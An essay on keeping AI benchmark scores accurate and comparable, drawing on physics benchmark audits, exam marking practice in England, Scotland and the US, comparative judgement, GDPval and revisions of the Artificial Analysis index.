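Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. For four of them, the auditors looked only at the 250 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They found the model at fault in 12. In 143 cases the question or the key was faulty, and in 95 the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

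These audits found real faults, but they could only raise Sol's score. In the physics part of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, the auditors removed 86 faulty questions out of 202, and Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. If Sol had earned nothing on those 86 questions in the scored run, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The auditors had not checked the questions Sol passed, and some of those answers may also have been marked against faulty answer keys.

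Another benchmark in the study, on the theory of solids and liquids, suggests how much an audit of failures can miss. The auditors checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. Sol had failed all four attempts on only 14 questions, so an audit of just those would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty ones. Many of these faults may have been harmless ambiguities, but the auditors had to check the questions to find that out.

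Correct reviews can make a total less accurate if they cover only the failures. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 outputs deserve to pass, and an autograder wrongly fails 10% of the good outputs and wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones. It passes 54 good outputs and 4 bad ones, for a total of 58. A perfect reviewer then checks every failure and passes the 6 good outputs among them, which raises the total to 64. The score was 2 too low and is now 4 too high, because the reviewer didn't check the passes and the 4 bad outputs still count.

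Choosing which questions to review based on one model's failures may also favour that model over its rivals. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were almost level before the audit, and Sol was 3 percentage points ahead afterwards. On the benchmark where the auditors checked everything, Sol's lead shrank from 7.5 points to 2. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a bias, but an evaluator can avoid the risk by checking the same questions for every model.

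### An appeal route for AI outputs

Only the developer can appeal a mark on an AI output, much as a school appeals on a student's behalf. But the developer, like a team leader at an olympiad, has no reason to complain about a mark that is too high, so it is better for the evaluator to decide which marks to review. Some signs of a possible marking error are easy to look for, such as several models giving the same "wrong" answer, or an autograder and a specialist giving very different marks. Developers can still submit complaints, but each should be allowed the same limited number, or the company with the most staff will win the most corrections.

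A complaint should point to a specific error, such as a step the marker misread, a rubric line applied wrongly or a false statement in the key. Claiming that another expert would have given a higher mark is not enough. The reviewer should be someone new, and should mark the output before seeing the complaint, the original mark or the model's name. The reviewer should then read the arguments and decide whether there was an error, and must be free to lower the mark as well as raise it.

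The fix depends on where the error was. If a marker missed a line, the evaluator corrects that mark. If the key is wrong, the evaluator has to correct it and re-mark every model's answer to the question, including the answers that passed. If the question has two defensible readings, the evaluator can accept both or drop the question for all models.

The evaluator should also send a random sample of unchallenged marks through the same review, without telling reviewers which marks were challenged. In the example with 100 outputs, suppose the evaluator checks 29 of the 58 passes and finds 2 that should have failed. That suggests about 4 undeserved passes among all 58. The 6 rescued failures had raised the score to 64, and subtracting these 4 passes lowers it to about 60. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 2 errors, so checking every pass is safer when there are few enough. Otherwise,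 the evaluator can publish the score before and after the reviews, along with the number of passes and failures that reviewers checked.

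## Keeping scores comparable when rubrics, markers and tasks change

Suppose an AI model averaged 60 out of 100 on a set of research tasks last year, and its successor averages 72 this year. The new model may do better work, but the tasks may also be easier, the rubric more generous or the markers more lenient. The checks that evaluators run during marking can't rule out these other explanations, because they compare each marker only with this year's standard.

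### Moving the grade boundaries

Exam boards in England write a new paper every year and can't make it exactly as hard as the last one, so they move the grade boundaries. If a history paper turns out harder than usual, the lowest mark for an A might fall from 60 to 56.

The awarding committee starts with a prediction of how many students should get each grade, based on how this year's students did in earlier exams. Senior examiners also read scripts near the likely grade boundary and compare them with archive scripts that were on the boundary in previous years. Examiners can see the quality of the work only by reading scripts, but they find it hard to weigh a good answer to an easy question against a fair answer to a hard one. The prediction automatically allows for how difficult the exam is, as long as the relationship between earlier and later results stays the same.

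Moving the grade boundary also adjusts for changes in the rubric or in how strictly markers mark. In 2012, for example, examiners raised the GCSE English boundaries to offset generous marking.

AI evaluators can't use this method because they have no year group whose ability they can take as given. Predicting a model's score from its results on other benchmarks wouldn't help much. An exam board can rely on the link between earlier and later exam results because it has seen that link in many thousands of students, while an evaluator has only a few dozen models. A developer can also train the next model heavily on coding and hardly at all on research design, which breaks any earlier link between scores on the two.

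### Giving old answers to new markers

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to find out whether they are improving, so it can't assume that this year's pupils perform like earlier ones. It repeats some questions, and its current scorers re-mark a pool of answers from an earlier year, which NCES, the government statistics office that runs NAEP, calls trend scoring. NCES then compares the new scores with the original ones for each question. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* shows that scorers in 2020 re-marked reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012.

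Under NCES limits, agreement between the old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year, or within 10 percent for questions worth four to six points. This is a weak test of whether the new scorers are harsher or more lenient. Suppose two scorers in the earlier year agreed on 80% of answers, and the new scorers agree with the old scores on 74%, which is within the limit. If the new scorers gave one point more to all of the other 26%, the average would still rise by about a quarter of a point. An evaluator should therefore compare the averages as well.

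NCES stops comparing results across years when too much has changed. Pupils took the 2011 writing test on computers for the first time, and NCES did not link their results to earlier ones. It also has no cross-year figures for the 2008 arts test, because the scoring procedures had changed.

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, measured the error from not re-marking old answers. They studied an American licensing test for new educators, with 80 multiple-choice questions and 7 written ones. The testing company had used each of two versions twice, with the same questions both times. For each version, new markers re-marked 530 to 550 old tests, mixed in with the new ones. The table applies the shift in this sample to everyone who took the test the first time it was used.

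| Average total mark | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Old candidates, old markers | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| New candidates, new markers | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Apparent change | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| Change due to the markers | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Change due to the candidates | −1.5 | +1.0 |

About 40% of each apparent change came from the markers. The shifts look small because only about 34 of the test's roughly 114 marks depended on human judgement. On a test marked entirely by people, an equivalent shift would be 2 to 2.5 points out of 100. The new markers were harsher on one version and more lenient on the other, so a correction from one round of marking can't be reused for the next.

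Liao and colleagues also tried using only the multiple-choice questions to estimate how much the candidates had changed, assuming that the written answers had changed equally. Overall, this was hardly more accurate than ignoring the problem. AI evaluators would make the same assumption if they used a model's progress on automatically marked coding tasks to estimate its progress on research proposals. Re-marking the old answers with one marker each instead of two worked much better, with a typical error of only 0.1 to 0.3 marks.

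Markers don't always shift this much. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports a cumulative effect of drift of less than one point on tests with scales of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company and has an interest in this result, but the result isn't implausible. Relative to the scale, the shifts Liao and colleagues found were about three times this one-point limit. An evaluator can't know in advance how much their markers will shift.

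The choice of which old answers to re-mark can make marking standards seem to have changed when they haven't. Suppose last year's outputs averaged 60 and a single mark has a reliability of 0.5. An output that scored 80 probably had some luck, and a second marker would give it about 70 on average. If the evaluator re-marks only high-scoring outputs like this one, the new panel will seem about 10 points harsher even if it applies the same standard. Re-marking more of them will make the false shift look more certain.

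Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this problem with samples of 50 to 1,000 old answers. The usual statistical test gave far too many false positives when they took an equal number of answers from each score level, but it worked properly when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original answers. As an alternative, they compare the new marks with those a second marker gave in the original year. If outputs that first scored 80 got an average of 70 from last year's second markers and 70 from this year's panel, severity has not changed. They note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another.

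### Scotland's 2024 Higher History exam

Scottish students take Highers at about seventeen, often to qualify for university. The share of Higher History students who passed with a grade from A to C fell from 78.7% in 2023 to 65.7% in 2024, and the share who got an A fell from 36.3% to 23.6%, according to Tes' *Sharp drop in Higher history exam pass rate* (2024). Among the five most popular subjects, History had the largest fall in pass rate. SQA's *Course report 2024 Higher History* (2024) gives more than 10,000 entries for each year, so chance could explain only about one percentage point of the fall.

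SQA, the exam body, said the students had done worse, but some of its markers disagreed. Their complaints centred on the Scottish history paper, where they said students had to give more detail than before (Tes, *Ministerial statement demanded over handling of Higher history review*, 2024). One marker wrote that "it felt like the goal posts were moved after the exam" (The Herald, 2024).

SQA's *Higher History Review 2024* (2024), a review by SQA's own head of standards, concludes that the standard was no higher than in previous years. It confirms that the marking instructions were more detailed than in 2023, but says the added detail was meant to help markers be consistent and did not require students to be more specific to earn marks. An executive from WJEC, the largest awarding body in Wales, endorsed the findings. SQA's *Higher History Review finds marking standards did not change* (2024)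 says students could be confident that the pass rate reflected their performance.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The review compared question papers and marking instructions from 2019 to 2024, but the only student answers it lists are a random sample from 2024. These can show what markers rewarded in 2024, but someone would have to mark them to the 2023 standard to find out whether they would have earned more in 2023.

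SQA also relied on its markers' impressions, and 56 of 69 markers reported poor performance, according to its *Review of Higher History 2024* (2024). But markers who had unknowingly become stricter would also think the answers were poor. SQA's routine checks catch markers who depart from that year's agreed standard, so they would miss a change that all the markers made together. Appeals, which succeeded less often than in 2023, would miss it too.

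Most public criticism concerned the review's independence. Critics told The Herald that the review had interviewed only people linked to SQA. SQA replied that the senior examiners were practising teachers and that the review had considered feedback from 150 markers. Two of those senior examiners defended the review in Tes' *Higher history*, writing that some markers had found the standard harsher while others thought it was right. But markers had told The Herald that they could not give honest feedback for fear of reprisals. Members of the Scottish Parliament called for an independent review, but education secretary Jenny Gilruth backed SQA, according to Tes' *Gilruth backs controversial SQA Higher history review* (2024).

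An outside reviewer with the same evidence would have had the same difficulty. It would have been more useful to remove the marks from some 2023 scripts and have the 2024 markers mark them using the 2023 instructions. This would have tested the markers but not the more detailed 2024 instructions, which were written for different questions. To test both together, history examiners from elsewhere could have compared pairs of scripts with the same total mark, one from each year, and decided which was the better work. If they had usually preferred the 2024 script, it would have meant that students in 2024 had to do better work for the same mark.

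The Herald also asked why SQA had not lowered the grade boundaries. The committee that set them had decided that the students were weaker and the exam was no harder. If it was wrong, the boundaries made no allowance for harsher marking, and students got lower grades as a result. England's predictions from earlier results would have made a 13-point fall much harder to approve, though they could also have hidden a real decline. SQA may well be right that the students were weaker, but nobody re-marked old scripts, so its review doesn't establish that.

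### Splitting a rise of 12 points

An AI evaluator can keep scores comparable more easily than SQA, because it can give AI models the same tasks in successive years. Suppose the old model's 60 and the new model's 72 come from the same tasks, but the evaluator recruited a new panel and rewrote the rubric after scoring the old model. The new panel marks the old model's outputs, without knowing which model wrote them or when, first under the old rubric and then under the new one.

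| Outputs | Panel | Rubric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 60 |
| Old | New | Old | 63 |
| Old | New | New | 66 |
| New | New | New | 72 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. The new panel is 3 points more lenient, the new rubric adds another 3, and the new model's work is 6 points better, so half of the apparent 12-point improvement is real.

The 6-point estimate depends only on the last two rows, where the same panel uses the same rubric. The other re-marking explains why last year's published score was lower. An evaluator who can run only one extra round of marking should have the new panel mark the old outputs under the new rubric, mixed at random with the new outputs, and publish the old model's score as 66.

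The split between panel and rubric is less definite. If the old panel had re-marked the old outputs under the new rubric and given them 62, the rubric would account for 2 points and the panel for 4. The new rubric may also treat the two models differently. Suppose the new panel gives the new outputs 70 under the old rubric. The new model is then 7 points better by the old rubric and 6 by the new one, and the evaluator should report both. If the gap were 7 points by one rubric and 1 by the other, the rubrics would be measuring different things, and no single number could describe the progress.

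Several precautions are needed for the figures to mean what they seem to:

- The old outputs must be a random sample, for the reason that Donoghue and Sgammato give.
- Different members of the panel should mark an output under each rubric, since someone who has just given it 63 will remember that.
- Markers should see old and new outputs in the same layout.
- The old outputs must be complete, including any code or data files that the first panel could open.

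The evaluator also needs enough outputs. If each mark has a typical error of 8 points, the gap between two marks for the same output has a standard deviation of about 11. With 30 re-marked outputs, the average gap has a standard error of 2.1, which is too large to tell a 3-point shift from no shift. With 110 outputs, the standard error falls to 1.1, and the evaluator would detect a 3-point shift about 80% of the time. The 6-point improvement is less certain because the outputs also vary in true quality. If that variation is about 10 points from one output to the next, 110 outputs from each model give an estimate of 6 points, plus or minus 3.4. Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow this range.

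If the tasks have changed too, some of the 6 points could come from easier tasks. To check, the evaluator can have the old model do the new tasks. If the panel gives those outputs 69, easier tasks account for 3 of the 6 points. If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator has to repeat some old tasks, which a developer may have trained on by then. Liao and colleagues mention the equivalent problem in exams, where candidates remember an essay question and pass it on.

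### Choosing the better of two

The proposed test of the Scottish scripts uses comparative judgement. Each judge reads two pieces of work and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Judges' severity doesn't affect the scale, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can pick the same winner. Judges can also compare old work with new, which makes the method attractive for linking years. If 2024 scripts with 56 marks are as strong as 2023 scripts with 60, the board can lower the boundary from 60 to 56.

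The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each piece of work a strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

A has a 50% chance of being chosen when the two strengths are equal, 73% when A is stronger by 1 and 88% when A is stronger by 2. The computer finds the strengths that make the judges' actual choices most likely. AI leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one.

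Supporters of comparative judgement often report very high reliability, calculated as the share of the variation in estimated strengths that isn't due to estimation error. This figure can be inflated when the computer saves time by choosing closely matched pairs. Suppose eight reports are equally good and the judges choose at random. After two rounds in which winners meet winners and losers meet losers, two reports have won twice. Whichever of them wins the next round has beaten an opponent that already looks strong, so the model rates it even higher. These chance differences build up, and the estimated strengths spread out as if the reports really differed in quality. A safer check is to split the judges randomly into two groups, have each group judge the same work separately, and correlate the two sets of strengths.

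It can also be misleading to compare the reliability of comparative judgement with that of a single marker, because as many as 16 people may have read an essay that appears in 16 pairs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the marks of 16 ordinary markers raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.94. We can credit the act of comparing only if comparative judgement is more reliable than averaged marking that takes the same reading time.

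A more basic limit for AI work is that the method shows which of two safety plans is better but not whether either is good enough. Judges also don't have to explain their choices, so one judge may prefer a plan for its testing and another judge may prefer it for its clear prose, without anyone noticing that they disagree about what makes a plan good. Asking judges for a short written reason helps reveal such disagreements.

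### GDPval and the expert's work as a fixed point

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison of this kind with a fixed point. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created tasks from their own work in 44 occupations and supplied a finished piece of work for each task. AI models did the same tasks, and other experts in the occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. For 220 tasks, each model produced three answers and three people judged each answer.

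Every model is compared with the same human work, so a harsh judge is equally harsh on both sides. In 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. This is further from equality than it looks, because ties count for both sides. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win or tie 55%.

The judges agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an autograder agreed with them 66% of the time, a gap that Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5 points. If ties are rare, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the humans were about 21 points above chance and the autograder about 16. OpenAI still recommends human judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a newer autograder, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on GDPval tasks and found that its verdicts matched human experts' in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few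 comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

Comparing models with the same human work allows for judges becoming stricter or more lenient, but not for changes in what they value. Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy. If next year's judges care more about layout, models like Opus will gain on the professionals without improving. Hiding the models' names doesn't fully prevent favouritism. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that judges might have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

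Re-judging old pairs would reveal a change in taste. Suppose last year's judges preferred the old model's work in 48% of pairs, and this year's judges prefer it in 54% of the same pairs. Taste has moved 6 percentage points towards the model. But when judges agree only 71% of the time, detecting such a shift reliably takes more than 600 pairs, which is more than 600 hours of judging at an hour per pair. Scores would need fewer readings than choices to detect the same shift, because they also record how large each difference is.

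Models have since passed the professionals, and the fixed point becomes less useful as they move further ahead. When a model wins half of its comparisons, an improvement of 50 Elo points raises its win rate by 7 percentage points. When it already wins 95%, the same improvement raises its win rate by only 1.2 percentage points, and the evaluator needs about six times as many comparisons to detect it. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with work from progressively stronger models, so that the scale has no upper limit.

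Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has made similar changes to its own version, GDPval-AA, in which AI models are the judges. Its June 2026 update set human performance at 1000 on the Elo scale. The current version, described in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, instead fixes a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which means its work should beat DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856. Each figure has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

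If the current scale continues the one from June, DeepSeek would beat the human work 97% of the time and Opus 5.5 would beat it 99% of the time. Direct comparisons with the professionals would then give the evaluator almost no information about which model is better. But a chain of comparisons between models adds some error at each link, and a model can beat its predecessor on layout while falling behind the professionals on accuracy. Some direct comparisons with human work, by human judges, are therefore still worth making.

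A model is also a poor fixed point unless the evaluator keeps the exact version or its outputs. An October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 1746 on the same leaderboard, 146 points above the version that defines the scale. An evaluator who reran "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" as the fixed point and got the newer version would make every other model look worse.

### New versions of an AI index

Artificial Analysis also combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which it has revised repeatedly. When version 4.0 replaced several tests, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. The scores fell because the company had chosen harder tests, as the leading models were doing too well on the old ones to be told apart.

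Version 4.1, in June 2026, upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. For GDPval-AA, it also introduced a rotating panel of AI judges, raised the number of steps a model may take from 100 to 250 and set the human score at 1000. A change in a model's rating could therefore come from the judges, the extra steps or the new scale. To separate these causes, the company would have to run the old judges on the new outputs or the new judges on the old ones. In September, version 4.2 added two tests, dropped one that models had largely mastered and upgraded the grading (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

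In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several automatic checks to a newer AI model and applied the change to all its published scores, an approach much closer to trend scoring. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one version of Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, so subtracting the average shift from every score would not have been enough.

An evaluator can update all the published scores by regrading stored outputs with the new grader, which isolates the grader's effect, or by running every model again, which adds random variation between runs. Storing outputs is cheap and lets the evaluator regrade them if someone finds a fault in the new grader.

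Elsewhere, Artificial Analysis keeps the marking fixed. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the same AI judge always marks a given rubric item in AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, still grades HealthBench. Keeping an old grader makes scores comparable, but its mistakes also persist, and developers have more time to learn which answers it scores highly.

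A model's AA-Briefcase rating freezes when the model joins the index. This stops its index score from moving whenever a competitor arrives, but two models that joined months apart may have ratings based on different opponents. A difference of 100 Elo points changes the index score by only 0.75.

Scores can change even when the outputs, judges and rubric all stay the same. The latest version of AA-Briefcase changed only the calculation, to allow for judges who sometimes pick the weaker work. Suppose a judge picks the wrong winner 10% of the time. If one model deserves to win 80% of its comparisons with another, the judge will give it 74%. The old method would turn 74% into a lead of 182 Elo points, while the new one would recover the 80% and give a lead of 241. Artificial Analysis says the order of the models stayed largely the same, but anyone who compared ratings from before and after the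 change would see progress or decline that never happened.

Raschka (2026), who publishes a gallery of language models with their index scores, records the date of each score and checks the index version before updating the score. Readers can then avoid comparing scores from different versions, but they can't work out from a label alone how much of a difference between scores came from the new version.

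Human markers usually can't re-mark everything, but they may be able to re-mark a sample. Between June and October 2026, First Proof changed its problems, its referees and its grading system for AI-written proofs. It could measure the effect of the new grading system by having specialists apply it to a dozen of June's proofs, which would take them about 18 days in total at a day and a half per proof. Measuring the effect of the new referees would be harder, because a referee who can judge October's problem in one field may be unable to judge June's in another.
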